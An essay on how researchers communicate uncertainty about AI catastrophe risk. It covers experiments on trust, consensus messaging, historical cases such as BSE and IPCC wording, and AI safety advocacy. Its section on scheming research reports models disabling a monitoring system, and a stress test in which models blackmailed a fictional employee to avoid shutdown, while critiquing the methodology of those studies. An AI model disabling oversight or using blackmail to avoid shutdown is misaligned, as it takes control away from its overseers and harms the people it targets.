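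Two newer meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, suggest that the effects are small or absent. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reports of disagreement lowered favourable attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. Ranges and other numerical uncertainty lowered them by 0.15, although Gustafson and Rice had found that ranges did no harm. Neither kind of uncertainty affected how credible people found the message.

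These results fit together if trust in a researcher is separate from agreement with the researcher's claim. People seem to keep trusting a researcher who gives a range while becoming slightly less convinced of the conclusion. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations is too small to notice in conversation, though it could matter in a close vote. The shift is also reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, because people should give a number less weight once they learn it has a wide margin of error.

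The negative effects found in these experiments are often losses of persuasive power. For smoking or the climate, researchers could fairly assume that the message was right and that less belief was worse, but nobody can assume that about AI catastrophe. Someone who hears how far apart LeCun's and Hinton's estimates are may become less sure that disaster is coming. That would count as a negative effect in an experiment, but the person may simply be better informed. AI researchers also can't easily avoid mentioning disagreement, because it is the main form their uncertainty takes. They could present it as a range, which the public seems to tolerate better, but a range of 0.01% to 20% would make a disagreement between two people look like a measurement with a wide margin of error.

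The effect of admitting uncertainty may also depend on listeners' existing opinions. In a 2015 experiment with 338 students, reading that scientists disagreed about a vaccine's safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such split over immigration figures. Dries, McDowell and colleagues proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025) that admitting uncertainty reduces trust most among people who already agree with the evidence. If this holds for AI, a researcher who hedges a warning may disappoint people who are already worried and gain some respect from doubters.

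### Telling people that experts agree

Health and climate campaigners have relied on the idea that agreement can strengthen a message, and Sander van der Linden, one of the psychologists behind the experiments on ranges, turned it into a theory. In a 2015 study of about 1,100 Americans, he and three colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change. Those participants' estimates of the consensus rose sharply. The team argued that the new estimate worked as a "gateway" that made people more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which in turn made them more likely to support action.

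Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape people's views of science, reanalysed the data in 2017. He pointed out that although the statistical model had linked the message to beliefs about climate change and support for public action, people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group on either. Van der Linden and colleagues answered in 2019 with a larger replication on 6,301 Americans, in which the message again raised perceived consensus a good deal and the beliefs that followed from it a little.

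Later work has mostly confirmed both sides. A 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food found that a single consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. A 2024 study tested the climate message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message corrected misperceptions of the consensus and slightly raised belief and worry, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

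People who distrust scientists may react differently, though the evidence conflicts. Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review describes two experiments by Aklin and Urpelainen, with a total of 3,331 participants, that varied the share of experts who supported an environmental policy, using levels such as 60%, 80% and 98%. More agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists and decreased it among people who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. In the 27-country study, by contrast, the consensus message changed perceptions of the consensus most among people with little trust in climate scientists. Campaigners may therefore face a backlash from people who distrust scientists, but it isn't certain.

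AI researchers have no 97% consensus about extinction, so the direct lesson for them is limited. But the research suggests that they would gain less from a consensus than is often supposed, since even announcing a true and overwhelming one barely changed what people wanted governments to do. It also suggests that an opponent who advertises disagreement may change what the public thinks scientists believe far more than what the public wants done.

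### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have adapted the idea of vaccination to protect people from misleading claims. They warn people that someone will try to mislead them, then show them a weakened version of the trick and explain what is wrong with it. Two 2017 studies tested this method against manufactured doubt about climate change. According to Gustafson and Rice, both found that talk of disagreement made scientists seem less certain and that a warning could remove this effect.

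In the larger study, van der Linden and colleagues showed 2,167 Americans material from the Oregon petition, which claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists rejected the case for human-caused global warming. The 97% message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, but almost all of that gain disappeared when they saw the petition straight afterwards. About a third of the gain remained when people received a general warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. About two thirds remained when they received a more detailed warning, which explained that some signatures were fake and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

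John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker ran the other study. In one experiment, 714 Americans read news coverage that gave contrarians as much space as climate scientists, which lowered their estimates of the scientific consensus. The effect disappeared when participants were told beforehand how false balance misleads people. A second experiment used the petition, and some participants first read a warning that used a tobacco advertisement to show how unqualified people are presented as experts. The petition had little effect on them. It split the other participants along political lines, with supporters of free markets becoming less convinced of human-caused warming.

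The warnings could be specific because anyone could check how the petition was misleading. A warning that "interested parties will exaggerate disagreement about AI" would be accurate, but people might apply it to honest sceptics too, and there is no consensus to cite instead. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach people to spot misinformation, and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of true and false headlines alike. A safer warning would describe a misleading tactic, such as quoting a caveat without the question it answered, and would apply equally to people who exaggerate the danger of AI.

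### What people do with warnings about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly tested the effects of alarming messages, not of admitting doubt. Hoes and Gilardi varied what their headlines were about but not how certain they sounded, so their work can't show whether adding "but nobody knows how likely this is" would change anyone's mind.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions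 before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point jump in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. The survey offered answers in bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the team scored each answer at the middle of its band, so the median moved that far when the person in the middle of the ranking went up one band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 70% median is not a forecast of what will happen, because people were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

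The study can't show that the event caused the change, because it had no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and half of those who came are missing from the results. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the paper. The team acknowledges most of these limits.

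The differences within the audience are more interesting than the median, though the groups were tiny. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answers also rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. The paper treats this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It could equally be a warning, because nobody has good grounds for confidence in a particular probability of AI catastrophe, yet people became more certain of theirs after an hour's discussion that included counterarguments. No version of the event omitted the counterarguments, so their effect is unknown.

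Believing that a danger is real is only part of what makes people support rules against it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some of it, and so were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. These correlations from a single survey can't show that raising someone's estimate of the risk would change which policies they support. If they do reflect causes, researchers who keep the public's trust by being frank about uncertainty would not necessarily win support for regulation, because that support also depends on trust in the government.

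### When someone quotes the caveat

In most of these experiments, a person reads one message and answers some questions. Gustafson and Rice excluded studies that spread the uncertainty over several messages, and Dries, Schneider and colleagues found that most of the experiments they reviewed used invented settings with no real communicators. In a political campaign, by contrast, the public may see only an opponent's version of what the researcher wrote.

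The opponent can change the kind of uncertainty as well as the emphasis. Suppose a researcher writes that the chance of a catastrophe is "between 1% and 10%". A lobbyist who reports that "scientists admit they don't know" has replaced a range, which reduces trust only a little, with a vague warning, which reduces it more. If the lobbyist adds a quotation from a sceptic, the range is presented as a disagreement. The experiments on ranges therefore show how people react to a careful researcher's own words. The results for vague warnings and disagreement are a better guide to how people react after an opponent has reworded the message. Even these results may understate the damage, because a campaign repeats its message for years.

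Only a few experiments include an opponent. The two on warnings used the Oregon petition, a real piece of political material. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used an invented opponent. Participants read 16 news items of about 50 words. In each item, a scientist made a claim and a second person called the findings "debatable". In half of the items, the second person had a stake in the answer, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. The participants were 105 Australian students, 110 people recruited online and 105 members of the general Australian public.

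People in all three groups trusted the original scientist more when the critic was an expert in the wrong field. They were much worse at spotting when the critic had a stake. Students rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had a stake and 6.05 when the critic did not, and the other two groups largely ignored the stake. The topics were politically neutral, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights, and people might pay more attention to money in a debate where they already know a lot of it is involved. Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will discount a doubt once they know who is paying for it. Every item included a critic, so the experiment can't show how much harm the criticism itself did.

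None of these opponents quoted the scientist's own caveat. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the first message later turns out to be wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes one by Charlotte Dries and colleagues, in which a health authority made a statement about a vaccine called CraVAX. Some participants read the statement as plain fact, while others were told the finding was uncertain, with or without an explanation. All of them then saw new evidence that the statement was wrong. Trust in the authority held up better among those who had been told about the uncertainty.

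*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022) found the same in a randomised trial on COVID-19 vaccines. Some people read a confident announcement and others read one that admitted uncertainty. When conflicting information arrived, trust in the communicator and intention to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident announcement. The trial found no clear evidence that admitting uncertainty had initially made people less willing to be vaccinated.

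AI forecasts change often enough for this to matter. Anyone who had presented the 2022 survey's date for machines outperforming people as settled would have had to explain a 13-year shift a year later. The two vaccine experiments did not include a hostile reader, and the bad news came from new evidence. A lobbyist who found a caveat that a researcher had left out would bring similar bad news, and would also accuse the researcher of having known about it all along.

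## Should researchers ever play their doubts down?

Leaving out a caveat gives lobbyists something to expose, but a warning that includes every caveat may never reach the public. Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist, described this problem to the magazine *Discover* in 1989. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, which requires "loads of media coverage". So they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

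ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reprints the passage and reads it as an attack on sound-bite journalism, but opponents of climate policy treated it as a confession. Schneider recalled in an article for the American Physical Society that the economist Julian Simon used part of it to accuse him of favouring exaggeration while recording a debate for Australian television in 1995. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, some critics added an invented line about "stretching the truth".

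The critics quoted Schneider unfairly, but even in the full passage he suggests that scientists may have to weigh honesty against results. His practical advice, which was better, was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back them with longer articles and books for anyone who wants the caveats. Comparing climate policy to fire insurance, for example, takes five seconds and makes clear that the fire may never happen. But few people read the books, and an opponent can quote the short version alone.

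### The argument against openness

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, went much further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argued that few people can check scientific claims themselves, so they trust those claims if the institutions behind them seem to work properly. But many people have a false idea of what properly working science looks like. They may expect good scientists never to argue about which data to include or worry about how a graph will look. If full openness showed them scientists doing both, they would wrongly conclude that the results were bad. O'Rourke (2018), in *To better enable others to avoid being misled*, highlights John's comparison with sausage factories, which don't necessarily sell more sausages by showing people what goes on inside.

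The obvious example is the emails that hackers took from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. Several inquiries found no fabrication, but a remark about a "trick" used in a graph sounded damning to people who had never heard scientists discuss their work among themselves. This supports John's claim that the public misreads ordinary scientific work. It is weaker evidence against openness, because the researchers had not chosen to be open, and their opponents chose which emails to publicise and how to explain them. Scientists also can't count on keeping such discussions private when someone hostile is looking.

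John also thinks the public needs claims that have met a field's standards more than it needs to know what individual scientists privately believe. This is sensible advice about the link between smoking and cancer. AI research has no established finding about catastrophe, so a researcher who followed the advice strictly could say almost nothing about it. A compromise would be to give a personal view and label it as personal.

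Moore (2018) replied to John with a case from medicine. In a 1961 survey, 90% of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argued that people often discuss the public's distrust of experts, but experts also distrust the public, sometimes for no good reason. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% of doctors preferred to tell. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2021), also rejected John's position, which he called epistemic paternalism.

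John's argument depends partly on a prediction that people who see the uncertainty will lose trust they should have kept. The experiments on ranges and caveats mostly found small losses of trust or none, but they didn't show people years of a research group's arguments.

### When officials sounded too sure

British ministers played down their doubts about beef for most of a decade. In February 1989 a government working party reported that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease in cattle, was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials kept repeating the first part. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause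 of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which ten people had developed. This new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. The inquiry still called the "campaign of reassurance" a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed. It also found that officials had failed to explain the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the precautions, such as those keeping infected tissue out of food. The reassurance may therefore have increased the danger.

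American officials made a similar mistake about face masks. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public from the coronavirus, and added that health workers needed them. Five weeks later the government advised everyone to cover their faces in public, partly because of new evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. But in June Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, acknowledged that worry about shortages in hospitals had also influenced the early advice. Officials could have said honestly that they didn't know how much masks helped the public and that hospitals needed them more.

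That December Fauci told the New York Times that he had been raising his public estimate of how many people needed immunity to stop the virus. He had done so partly because of new science and partly because polls showed more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. "I can nudge this up a bit," he recalled thinking. Critics have since used this remark to cast doubt on his other numbers.

In 2007 one chapter of the IPCC's assessment overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers, saying they were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The chapter cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine interview with one scientist. Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. In 2009 an Indian geologist published a paper disputing that the glaciers were melting rapidly, and the panel's chairman called it "voodoo science". In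 January 2010 the panel admitted that the date was poorly substantiated. A British newspaper quoted one of the chapter's lead authors as saying that the team had included the claim to push politicians into acting, but he denied saying it.

Opponents of climate policy used the glacier date to attack the whole assessment, although the panel's separate volume on the physical science did not contain it. The same assessment had been too cautious about the ice sheets, but the overstatement caused the scandal. The scandal's effect on trust is hard to measure because the East Anglia emails had come out only two months before.

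These cases are famous because someone discovered the hidden doubts, so they make discovery look more certain than it is. Nobody can count the officials who hid a doubt and were never caught, or whose reassurance turned out to be right. AI researchers would probably find it harder than most to hide their doubts, because many people at the leading companies know one another's private views, some resign publicly, and both sides of the debate are looking for contradictions. They would also gain little, since even true messages about a near-unanimous consensus barely changed what people wanted governments to do, and they will probably need people to believe them more than once.

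### Playing down alarm

Many people worried about AI have been accused of the opposite fault, hiding how frightened they are. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly promoted milder measures to keep their influence. They called this lying, even if every public statement was true. Their main target was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add protections as its models become more dangerous. They said they had often been told that they were a minority voice, because so many people who agreed with them in private had endorsed these policies instead.

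Paul Christiano, described in the essay as the "loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often pointed out that risk would be lower if countries could agree to build AI later and more slowly, but thought this would be costly and would require clearer evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research answered that the essay attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them. He put the chance of doom at roughly 35% but thought well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%, so supporting them was consistent with his private opinion. Another reader argued by analogy that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone.

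That comparison is right as long as the campaigner admits to preferring $20 when someone asks. Another reader gave an example that is harder to defend. In May 2023 a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs. When pressed, he said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This was true, but it told the senators much less than his earlier statement.

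In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined lying as communicating in a way that predictably makes people more wrong, either about the world or about what the speaker believes. Most people would call some of this misleading, not lying, but the definition is a useful test. A researcher can simplify and leave things out without failing it, but a lobbyist who quotes a true caveat out of context fails. The test also gives John some support, because openness would fail too if it predictably misled people. But a researcher who has been open can still correct the misunderstanding, while one who has concealed something has to admit that first.

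Nate Soares argued in 2025 that people should say what they believe about AI dangers, "loudly and often". In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he described a dinner where guests told an elected official about their modest worries over Iran's nuclear programme, and the official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares had also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse his book, and five praised it strongly. He admitted that his evidence was partly filtered. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI had declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

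Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction. He thought the bill's mildness looked suspicious, because someone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. A friend who helped draft it thought instead that a slightly less controversial bill might have passed. Soares acknowledged that the bill's failure fitted both explanations, and his friend pointed out that courage worked in 2025 but might not have worked in 2023. One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

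The case for softening the message is stronger in a negotiation than in public. A legislator may have only twenty minutes and a bill to amend, and discussing a number like 35% could take up the whole meeting. But Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks policy groups worry so much about respectability that they neglect the simpler problem that most politicians have never heard of the risk.

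*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* objects more generally to strategic speech. It argues that nobody can predict how a statement will move the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider respectable, because opponents, journalists and allies all react. Campaigners who said "Defund the police" in 2020 expected the slogan to make milder reforms look moderate, but Republicans attached it to Democrats who had never supported it. People worried about AI spent years softening their language, and then ChatGPT changed the debate almost overnight, leaving them with a public position weaker than their private one. The essay concedes that the cautious years probably built some credibility. It also explains the events only in hindsight, a habit it criticises.

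Researchers who understate either their alarm or their doubt are not being candid. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster misleads people by mentioning only "some concerns" or by announcing that AI will kill everyone. Soares's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states roughly what he believes, but someone who thinks the chance is 10% can't honestly use it. Soares also suggests answering a dismissive person by asking what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Hinton, the laureate most people would think of, puts the risk at 10 to 20%, which supports taking it seriously but not Soares's near-certainty.

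### Claims about scheming, and an ape called Nim

Laboratory researchers can understate doubt without meaning to by describing an experiment too vividly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of research on AI "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

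They compared the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which delighted her trainers. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim often signed until he got what he wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

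Summerfield and colleagues thought much of the scheming research shared the field's old faults, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and words that implied human motives. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then showed them that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled a monitoring system, and the researchers reported that models "readily engage" in scheming. But those models may have been following a forceful instruction, and the researchers would need to repeat the test without it to distinguish that from scheming.

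Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the paper by Summerfield and colleagues showed that the tests rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that the methods were too weak to allow strong claims "either way", and that they wanted better research because they thought the risks should be taken seriously. Sacks repeated their criticism but left out that it applied to claims in both directions.

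Some of the criticised researchers thought the paper itself was too sweeping. Greenblatt felt people were lumping his work in with the rest, although the paper had praised his experiment's control condition. Sören Mindermann, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading suggested. Summerfield and colleagues do say that not every criticism applies to every study.

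The blackmail study also shows that an accurate report can lose its qualifications as it spreads. Aengus Lynch, its lead author, explained that the team kept closing off harmless options until the harmful one looked best to the model. If the model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they told it that the chief executive was on a plane. Evan Hubinger, also on the team, said they had always put it "front-and-centre" that this was a stress test and not normal use, but most of the news coverage did not emphasise this. The researchers had stated their doubts, so they were less at fault than the headlines suggest. However, Lynch had also wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", and a team with that aim can expect readers to remember the shock.

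Harry Mayne, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggested treating demonstrations of model misbehaviour as a legitimate way to alert policymakers, but keeping them separate from scientific measurements of how often models misbehave. This would have helped in 2025. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face made it harder to dismiss misbehaviour as an effect of contrived scenarios, but the studies that lacked controls are still flawed.

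Summerfield and colleagues could have kept their criticism quiet because someone like Sacks could use it, but other critics, including a Google DeepMind employee, were already making similar complaints. If people inside the safety field had stayed silent, the only criticism would have come from those who wanted to abandon the tests.

### Hubinger's two claims

On 8 September 2026 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Jacob Coxon's resignation warning, which said that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If these accounts are right, an insider exposed the concealment that Leahy and Alfour had complained about. Axios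 reporters had heard growing alarm from dozens of people at the AI companies, though the public can't check what any executive says in private.

As McGreevy reports, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He added that "the risk from present models is low". These claims are compatible because his worry was about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

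A campaigner for a ban could quote only the 10%, and a company resisting regulation could quote only the "low". The 10% dominated the news. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out both the decade and the low present risk. A brief report on the website of the radio station Gaydio, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, included both. It also described a letter in which Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in calling for an international treaty on AI.

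Critics gave conflicting explanations of the post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw it either as a public relations disaster or as deliberate marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* called the rhetoric "deranged" and presented a forecast as a threat. Hubinger may simply have written what he thought, since neither a wish to sell shares nor a wish to spread panic explains the whole statement well. Admitting that the company has no plan is unlikely to attract investors, and stressing that today's products are safe is unlikely to cause panic.

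In the post, he was candid about his opinion but much less informative about his uncertainty. ">10%" has no upper limit, and he didn't say there whether it assumed that companies would keep racing. Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a crash estimate from an aircraft maker's head of safety. He accurately called the estimate personal, but that didn't tell readers how little evidence lay behind it.

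Hubinger's claim about present models may prove riskier for him than his 10% forecast. A decade without a catastrophe would hardly refute the forecast, but one serious accident with a current model could make "low" sound like the ministers' assurances about beef. Unlike the ministers, he published the reassurance together with the warning.

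## How can an uncertain risk be worded so that it is hard to misuse?

Hubinger's readers had to guess what "low" meant in numbers and how good the evidence was for either of his claims. Climate scientists have tried to spare their readers this guesswork. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the report's authors common rules for describing uncertainty. These rules are the best-known example of calibrated language, which uses fixed words for stated probability ranges or levels of confidence.

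### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors can describe how probable an outcome is with one of seven terms.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a separate judgement of how well supported a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then use both grades to choose a level of confidence from very low to very high. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can say with high confidence that heads is "about as likely as not". The guidance doesn't allow that phrase as a way of saying "we don't know".

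Under the rules, authors should also have high or very high confidence before giving a probability for a single event. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report and explain those two grades. An IPCC-style chapter on AI catastrophe would therefore probably report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability of its own.

Authors must also write a traceable account, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind each main finding, so that readers can see where a judgement came from. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to settle on one view and become overconfident in it. They also encourage authors to describe unlikely extremes, which can matter most when the harm would be large and irreversible.

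### What readers make of the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and judge what probability each was meant to convey. Some readers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table defining the terms, and others saw a range printed beside each term, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

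Without the range printed beside the words, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, only a little too low, but a quarter of readers put it below 70%. Printing the range raised the median to 90%. Readers did much worse with "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%. Their median was 33% without the range and 17% with it. Letting readers open the table helped only slightly, probably because few people look up a word they think they know.

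The pattern held in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) writes that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net, 27% of those who saw only the words understood them correctly, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numbers. Printing the numbers is therefore an easy improvement, but most people still misunderstand the terms.

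Budescu attributes part of the problem to the IPCC's cut-offs, because people use "very likely" and "very unlikely" more loosely than the panel does. His team used Americans' answers to work out cut-offs closer to ordinary speech. Among Australian and British readers, about 40% of interpretations matched the new cut-offs, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He also objects to the overlap between categories, which lets an author call a 99% probability "likely". A drawback of the new cut-offs is that "very likely" would cover lower probabilities than it does now.

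Other critics find the confidence terms harder to defend than the likelihood terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement adds little more than "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that the framework had not changed since 2010, even though critics had found that authors applied it inconsistently and that its scales were hard to tell apart.

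Using the IPCC's likelihood scale in AI reports would make serious risks easy to play down. The median researcher in Grace's survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely". An airline would not describe a 5% chance of a crash that way. An official could use the phrase correctly and still sound like the working party that thought BSE "most unlikely" to harm people, and a lobbyist could quote it without the number. The scale's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. For a disaster that could kill everyone, that difference could decide whether a costly precaution is worthwhile. AI researchers could borrow the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement, but they would need numbers for small probabilities.

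### How the AI assessments word it

Bengio and colleagues don't define any probability words in the opening of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the summary they call it "plausible" that AI progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Those possibilities cover nearly everything that could happen, so a policymaker learns almost nothing from the word. They also write that adoption of AI "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but readers of this report have to guess what probability is meant.

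The 2025 edition was vaguer about loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. This was an honest account of the disagreement, but without numbers or any indication of how many experts held each view, readers could pick whichever view suited them. For 2026 the team added forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which give readers something more definite to quote.

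In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first report, which doesn't set out a scale of likelihood or confidence either. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", where "may" could mean almost any probability above zero. It was more careful in a section listing examples of what it could not yet conclude. There it wrote, for instance, that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Loss of control is not among the examples, so a reader could wrongly infer that the panel had reached a confident conclusion about it.

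The panel dealt with loss of control in September, in a brief on the Hugging Face attack. On its page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it says that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), makes this point in the same sentence as a caveat that the panel doesn't treat the uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable", so anyone who quotes the first half as reassurance has to leave out the second.

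The same press release also includes the much stronger claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no grade of evidence or agreement attached. A campaigner would choose that claim to quote. Careful wording in a brief doesn't help much if the organisation's own publicity is less careful.

Journalists can also garble cautious wording without meaning any harm. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* doesn't match the July findings. The newspaper's social media headline, about AI outpacing scientific understanding, was much closer. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) is that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but in the summary, respondents put the chance of AI doing something catastrophic within five years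 at 20%. The headline writer seems to have turned a probability into a share of people, which would mean that the other four in five scientists weren't worried.

### Is "p(doom)" falsely precise?

Many people object to any single figure for the chance of doom. A figure such as 10% looks like the result of a calculation, but the person who gave it might have said 5% or 20% if the question had been worded differently. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching a statement's precision to that of the evidence. A bare "10%" doesn't do this, and it would also break the IPCC's rule on confidence.

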